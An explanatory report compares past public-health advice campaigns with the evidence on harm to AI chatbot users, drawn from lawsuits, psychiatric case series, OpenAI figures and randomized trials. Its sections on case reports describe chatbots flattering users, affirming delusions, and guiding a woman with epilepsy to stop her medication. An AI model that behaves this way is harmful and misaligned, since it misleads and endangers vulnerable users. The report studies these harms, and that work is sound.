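Soumerai and colleagues compared the number of Reye's syndrome cases with press coverage. Four national newspapers and a large set of magazines published almost nothing on the link with aspirin in 1979 and 1980, then more than 30 articles in 1982, when the number of cases dropped sharply. The industry's resistance may have helped, since the dispute kept the subject in the news for years. Newspapers could be blunter than the government, whose broadcasts used the phrase "a possible association with medicines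 containing salicylate". In a survey published in 1986, 98 percent of pharmacists and 91 percent of pediatricians said they had stopped recommending aspirin for a child's fever or pain.

Some of the decline may have come from changes in diagnosis, because during the 1980s doctors learned to recognize inherited metabolic disorders that look just like Reye's syndrome. *Whatever happened to Reye's syndrome?* (1999) traced 26 Australian survivors about ten years later and found that 18 had since received another diagnosis. Under stricter criteria, only six of the original 49 Australian patients probably had the syndrome, and none certainly did. The paper concludes that better diagnosis probably explains the syndrome's disappearance.

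Australia is an odd place to test the aspirin theory, however, because few children there took aspirin. *Reye's syndrome*, by Orlowski, Campbell and Goldstein, found that 4 of the 49 patients had taken it, compared with 3 of 94 controls. Most illnesses there that look like Reye's syndrome would have another cause. In the United States, by contrast, 82 percent of the patients with a reported blood test had detectable salicylates, the group of drugs that includes aspirin. The share fell from 84 percent in 1981–86 to 67 percent in 1987–97, as one would expect if the warnings had mainly prevented cases that involved aspirin.

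The lowest US counts of Reye's syndrome are also too low. *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* (2000) found 48 cases reported to CDC over those four years, while hospital records suggested about 284 admissions. Even the higher figure is only 71 a year, and nobody had checked that those patients met CDC's definition. The warnings probably account for most of the fall in cases, though some of the children counted in 1980 would get a different diagnosis today.

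Britain acted later but went further. In June 1986 a government committee advised against aspirin for children under 12, and companies withdrew children's aspirin from sale. For *Trends in the incidence of Reye's syndrome and the use of aspirin* (1990), Porter, Robinson and colleagues interviewed parents of feverish children in hospitals in Belfast and London. The share of these children who had received aspirin in the three weeks before admission fell from 26 percent in 1985–86 to 2 percent in 1988–89. Yet only 19 of the 101 parents in the later survey knew of any link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome. Some parents had switched to other medicines on the advice of a doctor or pharmacist, and others could no longer find children's aspirin in the shops.

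### Seat belts and safety caps

Seat belt use is a good test of whether advice works, because observers can see it from the roadside. In the early 1970s, Leon Robertson and colleagues showed messages promoting seat belts for nine months on one of two cable television systems in the same community. They watched drivers on the road and used license plates to identify which households had received the messages. Drivers from those households wore belts no more often than other drivers.

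Laws had a much larger effect. Tho Bella Dinh-Zarr and colleagues reviewed studies of US seat belt laws in 2001 and found that belt use rose by a median of 33 percentage points and deaths fell by a median of 9 percent. Advertising can add to this when it tells drivers that the police are checking. Wakefield and colleagues report that belt use in North Carolina rose from 63 to 80 percent with the Click It or Ticket program, and a version in Washington State raised it from 83 to 95 percent. In Snyder's analysis, campaigns that publicized enforcement had an average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

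The police cannot see how a parent puts a baby to bed or whether someone checked a chatbot's advice with a pharmacist, so a campaign to change habits at home cannot rely on the threat of a fine. The lower figure of 0.05 is therefore the better guide to what such a campaign would usually achieve.

Child-resistant packaging protects children even when a parent forgets to put a bottle away. The United States began to require it for oral prescription drugs in 1974. Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the rule had cut deaths of children under five from these drugs by about 45 percent, and had prevented about 460 deaths by 1992. But the economist Kip Viscusi had argued in 1984 that some parents left the caps off because they were awkward, or trusted them so much that they grew careless about where they kept bottles. Similarly, users may switch off a confirmation step in an AI product if it annoys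 them enough.

### What nudges and defaults add

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. Examples include a reminder, a reworded letter or a different default. Defaults have some of the most impressive published results. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, though it varied widely between studies.

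Published averages can overstate an effect, because journals are more likely to print trials that found one. If many small trials test a useless letter, a few will show a large effect by luck, and those may be the only ones published. A 2022 analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds, by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the average fell to 0.04. The size of such a correction depends on assumptions about which trials went unpublished. Results also varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

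Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided part of this problem by obtaining the results of every trial run by two large US organizations that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the difference.

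Moon's trial of messages to mothers raised back sleeping by 8.9 percentage points, which is close to the average effect in academic trials. Because the trial included 1,600 mothers, its result is less likely to be a fluke than a small trial's, but a health department that sent the same videos to everyone should probably expect a smaller effect. The low average in government trials is weak evidence about product defaults, because most of those trials tested letters, emails and other messages. A default setting applies even to people who would never read a message.

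### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This training is perhaps the closest digital equivalent to teaching AI users a safe habit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of it with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

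The hospital system assigned staff at random to five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Anyone in the other four groups who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or a set of questions, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. The table shows the share who clicked for five of the ten emails.

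| Subject of the fake email | No training | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Which email people received mattered far more than the training, since about 2 percent of recipients clicked on the least tempting message and 31 percent on the most tempting. Over the eight months, 56 percent of staff clicked at least once.

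The lessons had little chance to work, because staff saw one only if they clicked. About a tenth did so in a typical month, so many people in the "trained" groups had received no training when the next email came. More than half of those who opened a lesson left within ten seconds. The 1.7 points therefore measure the program's effect on the whole workforce, and understate what a lesson might do for someone who pays attention to it. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who started one and left, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

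Ho and colleagues also found that staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course failed about as often as those who had taken it long before. This is weaker evidence, because everyone in the comparison had taken the course, so it would miss a small but lasting effect.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 fake phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the lesson that followed also raised the chance of clicking again by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because a mistake without consequences emboldens people. Lessons that appealed to emotion or told people exactly how to report a suspicious email largely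 removed this effect. This favors advice that tells people what to do over advice that explains the warning signs.

### When advice alone has worked

Soumerai and colleagues attribute the success of the aspirin warnings partly to how easy they were to follow. A parent with a feverish child could buy acetaminophen instead, which cost about the same and was just as easy to find. The illness was severe, the message was simple, and doctors and pharmacists repeated it. In a 1985 survey of 1,155 parents, more than half said they would give a child with flu or chickenpox only medicines that their doctor recommended.

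Back sleeping had the same advantages, and parents were not addicted to the old practice the way smokers are to cigarettes. But Wakefield and colleagues conclude that campaigns work better for one-off or occasional acts, such as vaccination, than for daily habits. Parents put babies to bed several times a day, though new parents may be an exception because they are forming a habit rather than breaking one. This would also explain why parents who already had a child were slower to change.

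Calling back before sending money seems to fit these conditions best of the habits an AI campaign might teach. People rarely need to do it, and the call takes a minute. Phishing training teaches people to judge whether each message is genuine, which gets harder as the fakes improve, whereas a person who always calls back does not have to spot the fake. The weak point is that a frightened person has to remember the rule while a fraudster is urging them to hurry.

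Limiting what an AI agent can reach is mostly a one-off act, which should make it easier to promote, but users lose some convenience, whereas parents who switched to acetaminophen did not. The precedent is least encouraging for the habit of turning to a person when in distress. Wakefield and colleagues cite a review of suicide prevention campaigns in several countries, which found that they improved attitudes toward depression and its treatment but did not change the rate of suicidal acts.

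## What case reports, company data and surveys show about harm to AI users

No country appears to publish a count of deaths or illnesses linked to AI use. The evidence comes from lawsuits, hospital records, fraud reports, surveys and OpenAI's analysis of its own users' conversations. Suicides and delusions are rare but severe enough that some reach a court or a hospital. Victims of fraud or bad medical advice usually find out that something went wrong, but people who depend on a chatbot, trust it too much or are losing a skill may never notice.

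### Deaths described in lawsuits

*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California by December 2026. In one of them, a father alleges that dark philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state could probably prove that charge without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a verdict might not settle whether it did.

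Court filings are valuable because they quote conversations that doctors and researchers rarely see. But the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the quotations, and most of the allegations have not yet gone to trial. Families can sue only if they find the conversations, and some of the suits concern mental illness or other harm rather than death. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor estimate of the number of deaths and could be too high or far too low.

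Even a complete record of a conversation can be hard to interpret. WNYC's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot may have done harm just by taking the place of a person who could have intervened, but without it she might have told nobody.

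### Delusions in patients' records

Doctors began publishing cases of "AI psychosis" in 2025. This informal term usually means that a patient's delusions grew or worsened during long conversations with a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first reports, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot's replies encouraged the belief. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

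Other published cases have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose chatbot agreed with his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but Shah and Morrin consider the chatbot one of several factors, not the primary cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. This may have made him harder to treat, but it can't have started the illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months before she reached the hospital. Her timing fits a causal role better, although she also had a fever and had gone a week without sleep.

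Two hospital systems have searched their records more systematically. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee looked for AI-related words in the records of patients with psychosis between December 2022 and April 2026. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 73 patients met the criteria. The researchers judged that 28 had AI psychosis and 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it, and a simple keyword count would have wrongly included them as cases.

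Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode. In 18, the researchers thought the AI had mainly amplified distorted ideas that the patient already held. Most cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The timing suggests that GPT-4o contributed, but the number of ChatGPT users was also growing quickly, and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about chatbot use and record it.

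In a larger search, Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible, since nobody routinely asked the patients about chatbots and only 126 had notes that mentioned one. The same notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The researchers emphasize that they haven't shown that chatbots caused the harm, and the figures can't be used to calculate a rate of harm or benefit.

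Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarizes a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose accounts of patients' chatbot use were overwhelmingly negative. One forensic psychiatrist said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. These clinicians mostly see people who are unwell, however, so they may not hear from people who felt better after talking to a chatbot.

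### What OpenAI finds in its users' conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed company figures. It estimates the share of users who showed certain signs of distress in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies those shares by OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, assuming the shares have not changed since October 2025.

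| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The first two rows describe the distress that people bring to ChatGPT, not harm from it. A large US government survey found that 1.4 percent of adults had made a suicide plan during 2023. That yearly figure isn't directly comparable with the weekly figure of 0.15 percent for ChatGPT users, but the weekly figure doesn't suggest that they are unusually suicidal.

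The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors. Suppose the true share of users with suicidal intent is 0.05 percent, or 500 in every million. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimated share would be about 0.15 percent, three times the true share. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially. The Future of Privacy Forum says in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that it knows of no scalable, highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings.

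Newer publications don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, of how well AI models respond in realistic conversations. The test can show whether a model's answers are improving but not how many users come to harm. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The company has a team that reads some of the most disturbing messages, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team as tiny and unable to keep up.

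### How many suicides to expect by coincidence

With so many users, many will die by suicide whether or not AI has any effect on them. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's users died at the same rate, the number of suicides among them would be

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year

or nearly 300 a day.

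This calculation makes three assumptions that aren't exactly true: that ChatGPT's users resemble the world's population, that the same people use it throughout the year, and that each user in OpenAI's total is a different person. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and almost never die by suicide, so the rate among users could be higher than 9 per 100,000. It would also be higher if many users live in countries like the United States, which had about 49,000 suicides in 2022, or nearly 15 per 100,000 people, according to *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* by Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues. The rate would be lower if users are healthier or better off than other people in their countries. The total could be wrong by tens of thousands, but it would still be far larger than the number of deaths in lawsuits and case reports.

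If one in ten of these 108,000 people had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, bereaved families could find nearly 11,000 such conversations a year without ChatGPT having caused a single death. Even a large number of case reports therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT caused any deaths. Adelson and Kinney's 1956 list of sleeping positions had the same weakness, since it included no healthy children.

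The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, either. If they raised the suicide rate among users by 1 percent, about 1,080 more people would die each year, and nobody could tell these deaths apart from the other 108,000. A 1 percent decrease would save about 1,080 people a year, none of whom would appear in a case report. Chatbots may well help some users and harm others. If so, case reports would record part of the harm and almost none of the benefit.

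If a transcript shows that a chatbot discouraged a teenager from talking to a parent, the company has a good reason to change the product, whether or not the teenager would have survived otherwise. The transcript may also be enough for a court to find the company at fault. But to learn how many deaths such a change would prevent, researchers would have to compare people who received such replies with similar people who did not.

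### Medical advice and a death from epilepsy

The causal link is easier to argue when a chatbot's advice concerns a treatment whose effects doctors already understand. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who had lost her job and was lonely. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT, which helped her reduce her seizure medicine toward zero and reassured her about warning signs. She died in early 2026. Doctors told the newspaper that reducing the medicine this way was unsafe and could trigger seizures. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents have sued, alleging that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license.

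This case is more persuasive than most because doctors already knew that stopping the medicine is dangerous, and because the conversations apparently record how she came to stop. She might still have stopped anyway, and people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. The diagnosis was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which, like SIDS, doctors use when they find no other cause. A researcher who saw only that diagnosis would have no reason to suspect a chatbot was involved.

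In an earlier case, a man developed psychosis after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic. He said he had chosen it after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors who treated him and published the case did not have access to the conversation, so they could not check what he had asked or what warnings he had received.

Nobody knows how common such injuries are. The patient safety organization ECRI named misuse of chatbots as the leading health technology hazard for 2026, but that ranking reflects expert judgment, not a count of injured patients. A count would also need to be compared with the benefits, since some people skip a needed doctor's visit because of a chatbot's answer, while others go sooner because the answer alarmed them.

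### Voice cloning and impersonation fraud

Losses from fraud should be easier to measure because fraud often leaves a bank record. Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for 2024, including $2.95 billion lost to impostors, such as people posing as officials, companies or relatives. These totals are too low because many victims never report a fraud. They also don't show how much of the money fraudsters stole using AI, because the FTC mainly sorts complaints by the fraudster's story and method of contact.

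Many victims of phone scams could not say whether the caller used an AI-cloned voice. Few people record their calls, and criminals were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before software could copy a voice. A frightened grandparent might have mistaken an ordinary impostor for a relative. The evidence is better when the victim is a large company and the police investigate. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

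Surveys give much higher numbers, which are hard to believe. In 2023 the security software company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said they had personally encountered a voice-cloning scam, and 77 percent of those victims said they had lost money. These answers would mean that about one adult in 13 had lost money to a cloned voice only a few months after cheap cloning tools became widely available. Some respondents had probably counted ordinary telephone fraud as voice cloning.

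Calling back before paying protects people from impostors whether the voice is human or AI-generated, so total impersonation losses would be a reasonable measure of whether a campaign teaching this habit worked. No other habit an AI campaign might teach has an official statistic that fits it so well.

### Young people who ask chatbots for help

The best survey of young people's use comes from RAND, a US research organization. In November 2025 it asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2 percent had, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people nationwide. The share was 13.1 percent a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*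 (2026). Nearly the same share, 19.8 percent, had received counseling from a mental health professional. Aquilina cites a British survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, of whom 25 percent had used chatbots for mental health support.

Among young Americans who had used chatbots this way, 42.8 percent did so at least monthly, and 63.3 percent had told nobody. The second figure is based on about 190 people's answers, so the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower. The figure still implies that parents and doctors are unaware of most of this use, which would help explain why so little of it appears in medical records.

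The 19.2 percent figure counts everyone who had asked for advice, including a student who asks how to calm down before an exam, so it doesn't measure harm. Nearly 92 percent of those who had asked called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND notes that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. People can like advice that is bad for them, just as parents liked that babies slept longer on their fronts.

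### Dependence, misplaced trust and lost skill

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users may have a heightened attachment to ChatGPT is the closest thing to a measure of dependence, but researchers do not agree on what counts as dependence. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening might be neglecting friends or might not have any. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating dependence as a possible behavioral addiction, but it is a viewpoint paper and does not estimate how many people are affected.

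*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides better evidence on misplaced trust, because its researchers analyzed real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave the user with a distorted view of reality, and found severe examples in fewer than one in a thousand. Claude most often created this risk by emphatically agreeing with what the user already believed. It also did so by giving confident answers about things that are inherently uncertain. Users most often risked being misled about what another person thought or felt, as happened to the 13-year-old in Aquilina's report, whose chatbot assured her that her crush liked her back.

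These conversations tended to escalate as users sought agreement and built on it. A campaign that warned only against invented facts would therefore miss much of the problem. Users might need to learn to distrust a chatbot most when it agrees with them about another person, which is a harder habit to teach than putting a baby on its back. The researchers rated only the potential for distortion and could not follow users to see whether anyone ended a friendship or lost a job because of a reply.

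Most evidence on whether AI users lose skills comes from the workplace. In 2025, researchers at four Polish medical centers reported on doctors who had begun using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the doctors were also busier in the later period, and the patients may have differed. The AI detected growths in images, so the result may not apply to chatbots. In a Microsoft survey of 319 office workers, those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. This could mean that AI weakens judgment or that people sensibly check less when a task is easy.

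### Why death registries and incident databases have no count

The National Violent Death Reporting System collects detailed information on suicides in the United States, combining death certificates with reports from police, coroners and medical examiners. According to *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), it has more than 600 variables and written accounts of each death. None of the variables seems to concern AI use.

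Researchers could try to add one by searching the written accounts. The same paper reports that a language model helped experts code a new variable, whether the person had been in contact with legal professionals, about as well as people did by hand. But this search would find only the cases in which an investigator had looked at the person's conversations and mentioned them, so a low count might mean either that chatbots were seldom involved or that the police seldom unlocked the person's phone.

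In England and Wales, coroners must write a report when they believe that action could prevent future deaths. The recipient has to reply, and officials publish the reports online. In principle they are a good way to reveal a new danger, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. A presentation by Emily Carter, published by Government Events (2026), quotes a study which found that only one in five suicides in these reports had been correctly catalogued as suicides. Researchers who used the official categories to find suicides, and then checked those for AI involvement, would miss most of the relevant reports.

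Coroners can also struggle to obtain online records. *Leo Barber*, a coroner's report from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, concerns a death linked to an online forum rather than a chatbot. The coroner describes asking Britain's communications regulator to obtain Google's records of the young person's activity. Google supplied nothing, saying that its US parent company held the data and that US law prohibited it from complying. A British coroner who wanted chat records from an American AI company could face the same obstacle.

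Incident databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024. These databases show what kinds of things go wrong, but their totals depend on what journalists cover, and one incident can involve any number of people. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the Danish study, with its 38 patients, as a single event. The automatically generated entry also states that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening illness and suicides, a causal claim the Danish researchers explicitly did not make.

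Collecting cases by hand presents similar problems. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) reviews harms from 30 chatbots and apps, including suicide, eating disorders and fraud against older people. It mixes real events with tests in which someone posed as a vulnerable user, and it acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal because nobody has monitored these harms systematically. The report calls for monitoring chatbots in a similar way to how regulators monitor approved drugs for side effects after they go on sale.

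### What a case-control study would need

A study like those that showed front sleeping was dangerous would start with a clearly defined group of cases. "AI psychosis" is a bad choice because, by definition, it includes only cases in which AI is assumed to have played a part. Researchers could instead take everyone in a region who had a first episode of psychosis, or everyone who died by suicide, and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of other people.

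A comparison group would be harder to choose than it was for infant sleep, because people in distress may turn to chatbots more often. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for advice. This could make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect on suicide. Suppose that 100,000 people in a population of a million are in distress and have ten times the suicide risk of the others, and that 40 percent of them use chatbots for advice, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. About 31 percent of the people who died by suicide would have used chatbots for advice, compared with 22 percent of the whole population.

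| | Suicides among chatbot users | Suicides among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 20 of 40,000 | 30 of 60,000 |
| Everyone else | 9 of 180,000 | 36 of 720,000 |
| Total | 29 of 220,000 | 66 of 780,000 |

Users and non-users die at the same rate within each group, but when the groups are combined, users die about 1.6 times as often. The controls would therefore have to match the cases in earlier mental health as well as age, sex and place. A study of psychosis could draw its controls from patients at the same clinics who had similar early symptoms but did not develop the illness.

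Researchers would also need to define the exposure. Front sleeping is easy to describe, but "used a chatbot" covers both a request for a recipe and six hours of conversation about a secret mission. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which tabulates published reports, notes that in one of them nobody had systematically measured how intensively people used the chatbots. A useful definition might be hours of use per week in the three months before the first symptoms, or the share of replies that agreed with a false belief. Researchers would have to exclude use after the symptoms began, since illness can itself lead people to spend more time with a chatbot.

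The product also changes over time. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update reduced undesirable responses in mental health conversations by 65 to 80 percent. If that is even roughly right, a study that combined conversations from before and after the update would measure two different exposures. The clinicians who judged such responses agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so researchers would need several raters who did not know which conversations came from cases.

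All of this depends on chat records, because people's memories of their conversations are unreliable and relatives often don't know that the conversations took place. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by researchers at UCSF and Stanford to review the logs of patients with mental illness, in one of the first studies of its kind. The logs could show how delusions develop during a conversation. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need logs from people who stayed well, who have less reason to share them.

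The study would need about 530 cases and as many controls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, if a fifth of the controls had the exposure and it raised the odds of the outcome by half. The New Zealand Cot Death Study had nearly as many cases. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year, so researchers could find enough cases in one large state, but they would need families, healthy volunteers and AI companies to give them the conversations.

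## Which habits and reminders protect AI users in experiments

Several randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the four habits an AI campaign might teach, but few tested advice. Most tested a product feature or a change in how much people used AI, and they measured outcomes such as loneliness, trust and choices in a simulation. None could have detected a difference in suicides, injuries or money lost to fraud.

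### Talking to a person instead of a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied 296 students in their first semester at university (abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). For two weeks, the students chatted with a supportive chatbot, texted with another first-year student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student were less lonely afterward. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, and its messages showed more signs of empathy than those of the human partners.

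This result supports the advice to turn to a person, but the students were not in crisis. The researchers also provided the other person, while someone in distress late at night would have to find one.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a trial in which French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 people and reports that they rated the conversations as enjoyable. A trial that large can detect very small changes, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its importance. The effect may also differ for people who choose to confide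 in AI without being asked to by researchers.

In a third trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. These participants also saw more people face to face and spent no less time working. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

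About 84 percent of the participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the benefit probably did not come from ending intimate conversations. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI system. Two weeks after the trial, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 183 of the 625 participants had stopped answering. The records of ChatGPT use that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups, so it is unclear what kept the effect going.

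Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of the break reminders that some chatbots show during long conversations. These reminders only suggest a pause, and users can dismiss them with one click, so they are a much smaller change than two weeks without AI, enforced by software. If removing AI altogether lowers loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a reminder would probably lower it by much less.

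### Who becomes dependent

In the best-known trial on dependence, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to talk for four weeks with a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

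The last result does not prove that heavy use does harm, though a campaign could easily misread it that way. The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, found some evidence for both directions. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected later.

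The chatbot's manner may matter more than the topic. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model internally to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one version or another every weekday for four weeks. Those with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, but their emotional and social health was no better. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a distant one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

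This evidence supports changing the product more than teaching users, who may not notice how warm the company has made a model. Users also rated the warm versions as more engaging, especially at first, so a company that tests its models in short conversations would tend to choose the warm ones, which produced more attachment.

Most people do not get hooked on a companion chatbot in a few weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games. Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the chatbot group said they had kept using it, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group who said they had kept playing. But only 65 people in each group answered, so the trial could easily have missed a serious problem that affects one user in several hundred.

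### The dispute over "not human" reminders

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against relying on these reminders. They say the policy rests on a false premise, since studies of people in relationships with chatbots find that they become attached even though they know the chatbot is not human. People may even confide more in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment.

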